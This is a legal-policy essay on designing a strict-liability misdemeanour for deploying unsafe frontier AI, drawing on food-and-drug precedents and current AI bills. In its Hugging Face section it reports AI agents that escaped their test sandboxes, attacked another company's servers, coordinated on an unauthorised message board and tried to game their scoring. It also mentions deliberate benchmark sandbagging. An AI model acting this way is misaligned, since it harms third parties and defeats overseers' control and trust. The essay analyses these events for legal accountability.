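# Designing a strict-liability misdemeanour offence for deploying unsafe frontier AI models

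## What is a strict-liability misdemeanour, and why consider one for frontier AI?

A strict-liability misdemeanour is a minor crime that a prosecutor can prove by showing that the defendant did what the law forbids, without showing what the defendant intended, knew or should have noticed. Congress has used such crimes since the early twentieth century, notably to keep bad food and medicine off the market. A similar law for AI would make it a misdemeanour for a company to release a very powerful model without first meeting set safety conditions, even if everyone at the company believed the model was safe. Depending on how the law was drafted, the executives in charge could be guilty too. Congress has not passed such a law for AI, so the food and drug cases are the best guide to how one would work.

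### The guilty mind and the classes of crime

Lawyers traditionally divide a crime into an act and a mental element, called mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"). Foster (2021), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Mens Rea*, sorts the mental states in federal law into loose groups. Intent, knowledge and wilfulness all involve awareness or purpose. A reckless person sees a substantial risk and ignores it, while a negligent person fails to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

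Strict liability removes the mental element from a crime. Suppose a shop sells contaminated milk. If the crime requires knowledge, the prosecutor must prove that the shopkeeper knew about the contamination. If it requires negligence, the prosecutor must prove that a careful shopkeeper would have found out. Under strict liability, the prosecutor need only prove beyond reasonable doubt that the shop sold the milk and that it was contaminated. In civil law, a person who is strictly liable must pay for the harm he causes, however careful he was. Strict criminal liability is more contentious because a conviction brings punishment and a criminal record.

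Federal law grades crimes by the longest prison term a court can impose. Under section 3559 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the maximum is more than one year for a felony and one year or less for a misdemeanour. A Class A misdemeanour has a maximum of more than six months and up to a year, Class B more than 30 days and up to six months, and Class C more than five days and up to 30. An offence with a lower maximum, or no jail term, is an infraction. An offence that punished companies with fines alone would therefore not be a misdemeanour unless Congress gave it a letter grade in its own text.

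### Public welfare offences

Federal courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress meant to create a crime without mens rea. Foster explains that when a criminal statute doesn't mention the defendant's state of mind, judges ordinarily read in a requirement, typically that the defendant knew the facts that make the conduct criminal. They make an exception for public welfare offences, which are regulatory crimes meant to protect health or safety, and read a statute that omits state of mind as imposing strict liability.

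Courts decide whether a crime belongs in this group by looking at what the statute regulates, whether it aims to protect the public or to punish wrongdoing, how easily the defendant could have learned the facts, and how heavy the penalties are. These crimes usually involve items such as explosives and toxic substances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, the reasoning is that people who handle such items are on notice that regulation is likely. Developers of powerful AI models could hardly claim to be surprised by regulation, but the models are also general-purpose products with many harmless uses, so a court might not treat them like explosives. A drafter who wants strict liability would do better to state it in the statute than to leave courts to infer it.

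The classic American example is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Section 331 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code prohibits a list of acts "and the causing thereof". The first is introducing into interstate commerce any food, drug, medical device, tobacco product or cosmetic that is adulterated or misbranded. Adulterated food includes food that is filthy, rotten or kept in conditions where it may have become contaminated, so the government can act before anyone falls ill. Congress has since extended the list to more than fifty entries, including refusing to let an inspector in and failing to register.

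Under section 333(a)(1) of the same title of the U.S. Code, anyone who violates section 331 faces up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Congress did not include a word such as "knowingly" or "negligently". The one-year maximum makes a first violation a Class A misdemeanour.

Even this law excuses some innocent violators. For example, a dealer is exempt from the misdemeanour penalties for shipping non-compliant goods if it bought them in good faith and has a signed guaranty from a US supplier that they comply with the Act. So a legislature can dispense with mens rea and still excuse people who took a specified precaution.

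### Dotterweich and Park

Two Supreme Court cases settled who inside a company can be guilty under this statute. The first involved Dotterweich, the president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, but did not claim that he had known about the adulterated ones. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. An appeals court reversed his conviction because it read the "person" punished by the Act to mean only the company, unless the company was a mere front for its owner.

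The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Dotterweich (1943)*. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Dotterweich*, Justice Frankfurter (1943) reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if the Act spared those people, firms in an illicit trade could treat its fines as what a House committee had called a "license fee". He conceded that the law might be hard on someone who had no idea that anything was wrong. But Congress had to place the risk somewhere, and it preferred to place it on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on customers who could not protect themselves. Frankfurter refused to define which employees stood in a "responsible relation" to a violation, and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

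The second case tested whether this reasoning extended to the head of a large organisation. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a national food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions at the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rodent droppings along the walls and a rodent-chewed hole in a bale of lime Jello. The agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, conditions had improved, but they still found rodent-contaminated food.

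Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. He said that after the 1972 letter his vice president for legal affairs had told him the Baltimore manager was already dealing with the problem, and that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. He also admitted that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

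In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Burger (1975) held for a six-to-three Supreme Court that the government makes out its case by showing that a corporate officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. The ruling reversed an appeals court, which had ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to look for any "wrongful action" by Park himself. Officers must look for violations and fix them, and they must also set up systems to prevent them. An officer can defend himself with evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, but the government can still convict him by proving beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power. Burger also noted that the Senate had voted in 1948 to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, and that House and Senate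 negotiators had dropped the change.

Lawyers call the rule from these cases the responsible corporate officer doctrine. How strict it is remains open to argument. Burger wrote that a "responsible share" in a violation implies some measure of blame. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought the majority had in effect described negligence, but objected that the jury had received no such standard. In his view, the judge had told them little more than to convict Park if they thought him guilty. The prosecutor relied on more than Park's job title, telling the jury that Park's system had failed three times. The first FDA letter also came more than a year before the Baltimore inspection. A jury might well have found Park negligent on those facts. The case is therefore a weaker guide than it first appears to how the doctrine applies to an executive who had no warning.

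### Frontier models and the law that governs them now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of what developers can build. Legislators usually define it by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, California's S.B. 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, combined with annual revenue of at least $500 million for the developer. New York adopted the same test in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU places its heaviest duties on models from 10^25 operations upwards, a tenth of the American figure. A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and more efficient training methods could bring dangerous abilities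 to models below the threshold.

California and New York require developers to assess catastrophic risks, take steps to reduce them, and publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and limit those risks. Developers must also report serious incidents. Illinois has approved a similar measure, S.B. 315, that also requires evaluation by outsiders. California and New York enforce their statutes mainly through civil penalties, which are payments to the government that don't require a criminal conviction. At the federal level, CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to their models before deployment.

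### Why supporters want a crime

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, sets out much of the reasoning for applying criminal law to frontier AI. He is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who earlier led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. He wrote after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. He thinks no existing criminal offence squarely fits that incident. His proposed offence would apply when an AI system caused serious harm, but a company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. This is not a strict-liability misdemeanour, though he does accept strict liability for regulatory breaches. One of his examples, a laboratory that ships a model without a required audit, is very close to the misdemeanour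 considered here.

Slabe first argues that a mental state is hard to prove. US law normally holds a company guilty of a crime that an employee committed in the course of the job. When an AI system does the damage, there may be no such employee, and the law does not recognise the system as having a guilty mind. One academic proposal would have courts infer a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour by its AI systems, but he doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern. Human decisions raise a similar problem, because in a large laboratory the people who ran the safety tests may not be those who approved the release. Under strict liability, the prosecutor would need to prove only that the company deployed the model without meeting the safety condition.

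The company also holds the evidence, including test results, internal messages and system logs, so Slabe would make it prove its precautions. A strict-liability offence instead makes the company's care irrelevant to guilt. How much this helps depends on the condition Congress chooses. A prosecutor can check whether a developer held a certificate on the day of release, but would still need the company's records if the condition were adequate testing.

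Supporters add that fines on a company fall on its shareholders, who did not decide to release the model. Frankfurter had the same worry when he made his remark about licence fees, and he responded by holding officers personally liable. An offence that applied only to the company would largely fail to solve this problem, although Slabe believes that even a corporate conviction damages the careers and reputations of those in charge.

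Finally, a criminal court can publicly declare the conduct wrong. It can also put the company on probation and order it to run a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe is sympathetic to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal of strict civil liability for frontier developers, but points out that damages only move money between two parties.

The main objection is that the offence would punish people who were not at fault. Justice Murphy, dissenting in Dotterweich, wrote that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no "consciousness of wrongdoing". Slabe adds that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that makes a conviction worth having.

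### Five decisions for the drafter

Anyone who wants to write the offence has five things to settle. The food and drug statute offers a precedent for each.

- Which act to prohibit. Congress chose the moment when goods enter interstate commerce. For an AI model the equivalent might be public release, or it might be the first use inside the developer's own company.
- Which compliance condition to set. Congress made it a crime to ship a product in a bad state, and also to ship a new drug without the required approval. An AI offence could likewise depend on a safety standard or on a licence.
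- Where to cap the penalty. Section 333(a)(1) stops at one year and $1,000, though a general federal statute on fines now allows more. Courts accept strict criminal liability more readily when penalties are modest.
- What turns the misdemeanour into a felony. Under the 1938 Act it is an earlier conviction or an intent to defraud or mislead.
- How prosecution fits with civil enforcement. Congress has added civil penalties to the Act over the years, and for adulterated food it made officials choose: once they impose a civil penalty on a firm for a shipment, they cannot use the Act's criminal penalties against it for the same shipment.

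## What crimes for AI developers have been proposed so far?

Only one proposal so far comes close to the offence outlined above. *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft federal statute, would have made it a misdemeanour to use a frontier model without a permit. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington non-profit, wrote the draft for members of Congress to adapt.

Other proposals target different conduct. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would imprison people for up to 20 years for building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to prosecute companies whose chatbots help users commit crimes. Slabe proposes punishing companies for failing to prevent harm by their AI systems. The proposals also differ in what a prosecutor would have to prove about the defendant's state of mind.

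| Proposal | Act | Mental state | Penalty | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill, permit offence | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | None stated | Six months to a year in jail, plus fines | Whoever used or improved the model |
| 2024 model bill, felonies | Training after a refusal, breaching permit conditions, defying an emergency order, lying in an application | Knowledge or open defiance | 10 to 25 years in prison | Whoever committed the breach |
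| Superintelligence ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to get round the ban | None stated, though "attempts" implies purpose | Up to 20 years for people, a "corporate death penalty" for entities | People and entities |
| Florida proposal | An AI product takes part in a crime | Undecided | Fines, payments to victims, a monitor, suspension of business in the state | Companies that own, control or distribute the product |
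| Failure to prevent AI harm | An AI system causes harm above a set threshold | None to prove, but reasonable precautions are a defence | Not fixed | The company that developed and deployed the system |

### The permit offence in the 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announcing the bill listed "civil and criminal liability measures" among the bill's main provisions. The fullest public commentary on these measures is *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the bill in his newsletter.

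By his account, a new federal agency would have sorted AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they were. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would have started in the lowest tier, free of restrictions. Developers of "high-concern" systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and for deployment. Each deployment permit would have covered one version of a model and one set of users, so a developer would have had to reapply after substantially changing either.

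Mowshowitz describes two groups of crimes in section 15. The misdemeanours carried six months to a year in jail, plus fines. They covered using or improving a frontier model without a permit, recklessly failing to meet requirements, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately sabotaging a benchmark score so that a model looked less capable and attracted less scrutiny. The felonies carried 10 to 25 years. They covered training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly violating a permit's conditions, knowingly making false statements in an application, fraudulently promising safety precautions, and ignoring an emergency order that the defendant had the power to obey.

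He mentions a mental state for every misdemeanour except the permit offence. The permit offence is therefore the nearest precedent for a strict-liability crime of deploying a frontier model, but a prosecutor would still have had to persuade judges to treat running an unlicensed model as a public welfare offence.

The question would have mattered in practice because a developer could break this rule by honest mistake. A system counted as high-concern if it had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if it was at or very near the frontier. Competent engineers could disagree about whether a model met that test. A developer can count training operations much more easily than rule out a dangerous capability that nobody has yet found.

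Critics also argued about how many people would need permits. Neil Chilson, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, complained that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and that anyone who bought, sold or received a single high-performance chip without the right form would commit a crime. The Center's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) called his critique "deeply misleading" and replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. Mowshowitz read the bill as giving such specialised tools a fast-track form of less than two pages. The form is a light burden, but if lawful use depends on it, a developer who forgets to file it would commit a crime under strict liability. A drafter would therefore do better to leave harmless systems out of the statute.

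The bill also drew criticism in the comments on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of Mowshowitz's post. One reader counted at least 50 measures without precedent in federal legislation and thought that enacting them together would do more harm than good. Another thought some of the penalties were too weak.

A year later, the Center published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) described it, the Act would require an independent auditor to confirm that a frontier system had adequate safeguards before a new federal office issued a deployment permit. Developers who spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt, so the permit requirement, kept from the earlier proposal, would apply only to a handful of very large firms. In its announcement, the Center promised a standard of care and clear rules on liability for AI-related damage, but did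 not repeat the 2024 reference to criminal liability. This omission shows at most a change of emphasis, since press releases leave out details. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center admitted that even this version was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025.

The later design would be a better basis for a strict-liability crime. Developers who spend $1 billion on training almost always know it, so they would seldom make an honest mistake about whether they needed a permit.

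### Would a developer be safer not applying?

Mowshowitz objected to the incentives in the 2024 bill because a developer who never applied for a permit would commit a misdemeanour, while one who was refused a permit and went ahead anyway would commit a felony.

Suppose a developer will train its model whatever the agency decides, and expects a one-in-ten chance of being refused a permit. If it doesn't apply, the person responsible risks at most a year in jail. If it applies and gets the permit, it commits no crime, but if it is refused, training the model is a felony that carries 10 to 25 years. Applying therefore exposes that person to about 1 to 2.5 years on average. If prosecutors are equally likely to win either case, a determined developer is better off not applying if it thinks the chance of refusal is above one in ten. This incentive is strongest for developers with the most dangerous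 models, because they have the most reason to expect a refusal.

A developer that would obey a refusal has more reason to apply, because applying risks only delay, while going ahead without applying is certain to break the law. Most large companies are probably in this position, since they can hardly launch a product in secret. The agency could also have ordered a developer that didn't apply to stop, and ignoring an emergency order would have been a felony. According to Chilson, the head of the agency could have shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. An order to stop works when a model runs on the company's own servers, but it comes too late if the developer has published the weights, because other people will have copied them.

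There is also a good reason to punish defiance more heavily. A refusal letter proves that the developer knew it had no permission, while a developer who never applied may have misjudged its model's tier. But the bill, as Mowshowitz describes it, gave the lighter penalty even to a developer who knew it needed a permit and had not applied. He could not see why such a developer should "get off light", although he thought merely using a model was different from improving one.

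His objection is therefore sound, but it doesn't count against having a misdemeanour. A drafter could make it a felony to deploy knowingly without a permit, whether or not the developer had applied, and keep the misdemeanour for cases where prosecutors cannot prove knowledge.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, which they define as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their definition also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. They would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules.

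Anyone who attempted to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

This crime differs greatly from a regulatory misdemeanour. With 20 years in prison at stake, a court would almost certainly require proof of a guilty mind. The ban on superintelligence also has no exception for developers who obtain a permit or pass an audit. The verdict would depend on whether a model matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which experts could dispute for weeks. Under a permit offence, the prosecutor would mainly have to show that the company had no permit.

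### Crimes that involve chatbots

Uthmeier announced his proposal on 8 September 2026. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that it would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime. It would target firms with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in Florida. Uthmeier chose penalties that suit a company because the state "can't lock up a company behind bars", he said in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

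The proposal grew out of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, who had asked about the busiest time on campus and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Uthmeier thinks OpenAI should at least have alerted the police. His office opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026. Florida also filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*.

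Uthmeier has not settled what prosecutors would have to prove about the company's state of mind. He speaks of products that "aid or abet" crimes, but in ordinary criminal law a person aids and abets a crime only if they intend to help. A chatbot can't legally have that intent, and its developers will rarely have known about the user's conversation with it. Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* lists the legal standard for companies among the open questions.

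The investigation of OpenAI illustrates some of the work involved when an offence depends on a state of mind. Uthmeier told reporters that he wanted to know how much executives knew about the crimes and how closely they were involved. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, his office sought organisational charts for three dates and a list of every employee working on ChatGPT.

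Florida could avoid that work by dropping the mental element, but the resulting offence would be harsher than a strict-liability deployment offence. A developer might do everything the law required before release and still be guilty because of what one user did a year later. Under a deployment offence, a developer can at least find out on the day of release whether it is complying.

The US Senate Judiciary Committee has approved the GUARD Act, which would regulate AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance). According to *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech*, a hostile opinion piece in The Blaze, the bill would impose access limits, design rules and disclosure duties, with civil and criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. A frontier developer could easily afford one fine, but not if prosecutors counted every user as a separate violation.

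The article's main complaint is that the bill interferes with developers' editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects. A permit offence would face a similar challenge. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it.

*Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* describes a bill aimed instead at people who intend to misuse AI. House Bill 4667 would make it a felony, with a mandatory eight-year sentence, to develop, possess or use an AI system with intent to commit a crime. The typical defendant would be a fraudster who clones the voice of a victim's relative. A company that released a dangerous model to sell subscriptions would not be liable under the bill, because it would not have intended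 to commit a crime.

### Perjury in California's S.B. 1047

Early drafts of California's S.B. 1047, the frontier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created criminal liability indirectly, by making developers assess a model's safety and certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. One draft required a developer to determine whether it could vouch for the safety of a covered model. Chilson objected that developers would have to prove a negative, namely that nobody could ever use their product to cause critical damage.

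That objection overstates the threat of prosecution. A person commits perjury only by swearing to something they know is false, so an engineer who signed in good faith but was wrong would have committed no crime. Legislators replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties before passing the bill.

The idea could still be useful in a strict-liability statute. A named executive who must sign a statement that the model has passed its audit will find it hard to claim later that he didn't know an audit was necessary. The signature would do little to help prove the misdemeanour, which needs no proof of knowledge, but it could help prove a felony.

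### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe bases his design on a British fraud law. By his account, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 applies when a person associated with a large organisation, such as an employee, commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then also guilty, unless it proves on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew about the fraud. The UK already had similar offences for bribery and tax evasion.

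In the AI version, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, regardless of what the system "knew" or "intended". The prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant company developed and deployed the system, and Slabe would count internal use as deployment. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

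Slabe prefers his own offence to a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system as an employee of any company that controls it and benefits from what it does. Existing US law on corporate crime would then cover the system's actions. Slabe objects that the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt under this rule. Prosecutors would also have to match the AI system's behaviour to the elements of an existing crime, which Slabe's offence would not require.

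Unlike the British model in section 199, which requires a person to have committed fraud before the company can be guilty, Slabe's offence doesn't require anyone to have committed a crime. The harm threshold therefore has to separate criminal cases from ordinary accidents, and it would be hard to set. Slabe himself describes the damage from July's attack on Hugging Face, which prompted his article, as contained. A threshold high enough to keep minor mishaps out of the criminal courts might also have excluded that attack.

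Slabe's American precedents support only part of his design. He cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, but that crime requires a wilful failure. He also cites the defence of powerlessness in the Park case, but under Park the government bears the final burden of proof, whereas Slabe would leave it on the company throughout.

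### Strict liability or a defence of reasonable precautions?

Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for harm partly because courts resist it when penalties are severe. His other main argument is that convicting careful laboratories along with careless ones would deter work that the public wants. Strict liability usually applies to activities with a narrow purpose, such as transporting nuclear waste, so society loses little if the law discourages some of them. AI has far more beneficial uses. He also expects that a strict criminal offence would be politically messy to pass.

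The argument that criminal liability would discourage useful work is strong against a crime of causing harm, because no amount of care can guarantee that a model will never do damage. It is much weaker against a crime of releasing a model without a required audit, because a company can avoid conviction by getting the audit. Such a law discourages useful work only to the extent that audits are slow, expensive or arbitrary.

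Slabe partly accepts the distinction, since he allows strict liability for missed reports and audits. But he says this about regulatory law and immediately adds that criminal law is different, so he may have civil penalties in mind. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) already goes further than Slabe does, imposing strict civil liability and ruling out the defence that an AI model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

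The best reply to Slabe is that a defence of reasonable precautions would turn every trial into a contest between expert witnesses, which the developer is best placed to win. Frontier AI is a young industry without long-settled safety practices, so a jury would have little to judge a developer against. The developer designed the tests, holds the records and employs many of the people who understand the model. It could also call witnesses from other laboratories to testify that they do the same. Slabe welcomes the prospect of "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public", but he admits that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, on how complex and expensive it would be to prove a pattern of harmful behaviour by an AI system. Prosecutors rebutting a claim of reasonable care would face similar difficulty and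 expense.

Placing the burden of proof on the company does help. If the jury can't decide whether the precautions were reasonable, it must convict, so a company with poor records would probably lose. But frontier developers are more likely to have thousands of pages of test results and well-paid witnesses, which put a company in a much stronger position.

Under a simple audit requirement, the prosecutor would not have to win a dispute among experts at trial, but experts would still have that dispute earlier, when an auditor or regulator decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

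The two offences would have applied differently to the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions from environments that it had not sealed "due to a misunderstanding". If the damage was serious enough, Slabe's offence would have required both companies to prove they had taken precautions, and Anthropic would have struggled to describe such a misunderstanding as due diligence. A deployment offence would have covered neither company unless Congress had defined deployment to include internal testing and required an audit before the testing began.

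On the other hand, Slabe's offence would not cover a company that released an unaudited model that happened to cause no harm. A deployment offence would cover that company, but not one whose properly audited model later caused a disaster. Congress could sensibly enact both offences, with strict liability and modest penalties for the missing audit, and a defence of reasonable precautions for the more serious crime of causing harm.

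### The political position

Neither offence is likely to become federal law soon. CSIS describes the Trump administration as consistently deregulatory on AI since the president's second term began. The Associated Press reported on 28 October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, and that Trump had brushed off concerns about the technology and warned the states not to regulate it (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Boston 25 News).

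Congress can override state AI laws by passing an Act, which a president's warning cannot do. An attempt in Congress in 2025 to impose a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws failed, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The policy writer Dean Ball drafted a milder alternative in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), with transparency rules for frontier developers and a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would also restrict state regulation, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

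The two representatives introduced one part of that draft in July. It would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under the text of *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), licensed outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks and governance were adequate. A stricter bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, according to Reason (2025). Either bill could supply the compliance condition that a deployment offence needs. If the Obernolte–Trahan bill passed, for instance, Congress could later make it a misdemeanour to deploy a model without the required assessment.

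The Associated Press reported that New York had just restricted how companion chatbots behave with children, that California had passed its own chatbot law in September, and that eight states had sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. Under the New York law, the attorney general can sue a developer for damages or to have a chatbot shut down. A bill in the New York State Legislature would go further by licensing high-risk AI systems, prohibiting some altogether and amending the state's criminal procedure law.

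Florida is unusual in making prosecution the centre of its plan. Its legislature will not consider Uthmeier's proposal until the regular session opens in March 2027, unless the governor calls a special session. If Congress barred state AI laws before then, Florida's options would depend on the wording of the ban. A ban on laws that single out AI would probably block a new crime written for chatbot companies but still let the state prosecute them under its general criminal law.

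## What exactly should the offence prohibit?

In its shortest form, the offence would read "No person shall deploy an unsafe frontier model." A court could not apply that sentence without definitions, because a developer could dispute whether its model is at the frontier, whether running it inside the company counts as deployment, and what "unsafe" means. The definitions are also a careful developer's only protection, since an honest mistake is no defence under strict liability.

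The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of each definition because it harmed another company even though OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion began during a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI tested its AI agents on difficult hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated computing environments. Without any human directing them to, they got out, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. In doing so, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

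Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A smaller share came from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

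The evidence on whether OpenAI was careless is mixed. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But it had not switched on the monitoring it used for many of its training runs. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had also seen agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

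The outside investigators cannot settle the question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but even that leaves out the warning in late May. A prosecutor who had to prove negligence would rely heavily on the defendant's account of its own mistakes.

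### Which models and which companies?

American legislators have mostly started with a threshold for training compute and then added a test based on money. California's S.B. 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that the developer does later, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws.

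New York began with a different test. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version that required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. That version also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that legislators changed the test for covered companies, which had depended on compute spending.

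Illinois followed California when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the Obernolte–Trahan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the compute threshold but sorts companies by both revenue and spending.

| Law or bill | Which models | Which companies |
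|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Training cost above $100 million plus a compute threshold, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | No separate test |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Over $100 million spent on compute in total |
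| California S.B. 53, Illinois S.B. 315 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties at about $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |

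S.B. 53 provides good criteria for choosing among these tests. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria matter most for a crime that a developer can commit by mistake.

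Compute does fairly well on the first two questions because developers plan and record how much they use, though outsiders would usually need the company's records to check. Cost is harder to establish. S.B. 1047 would have priced compute at the average market rate when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis. The verdict in a criminal trial could then depend on the market price of cloud computing two years earlier.

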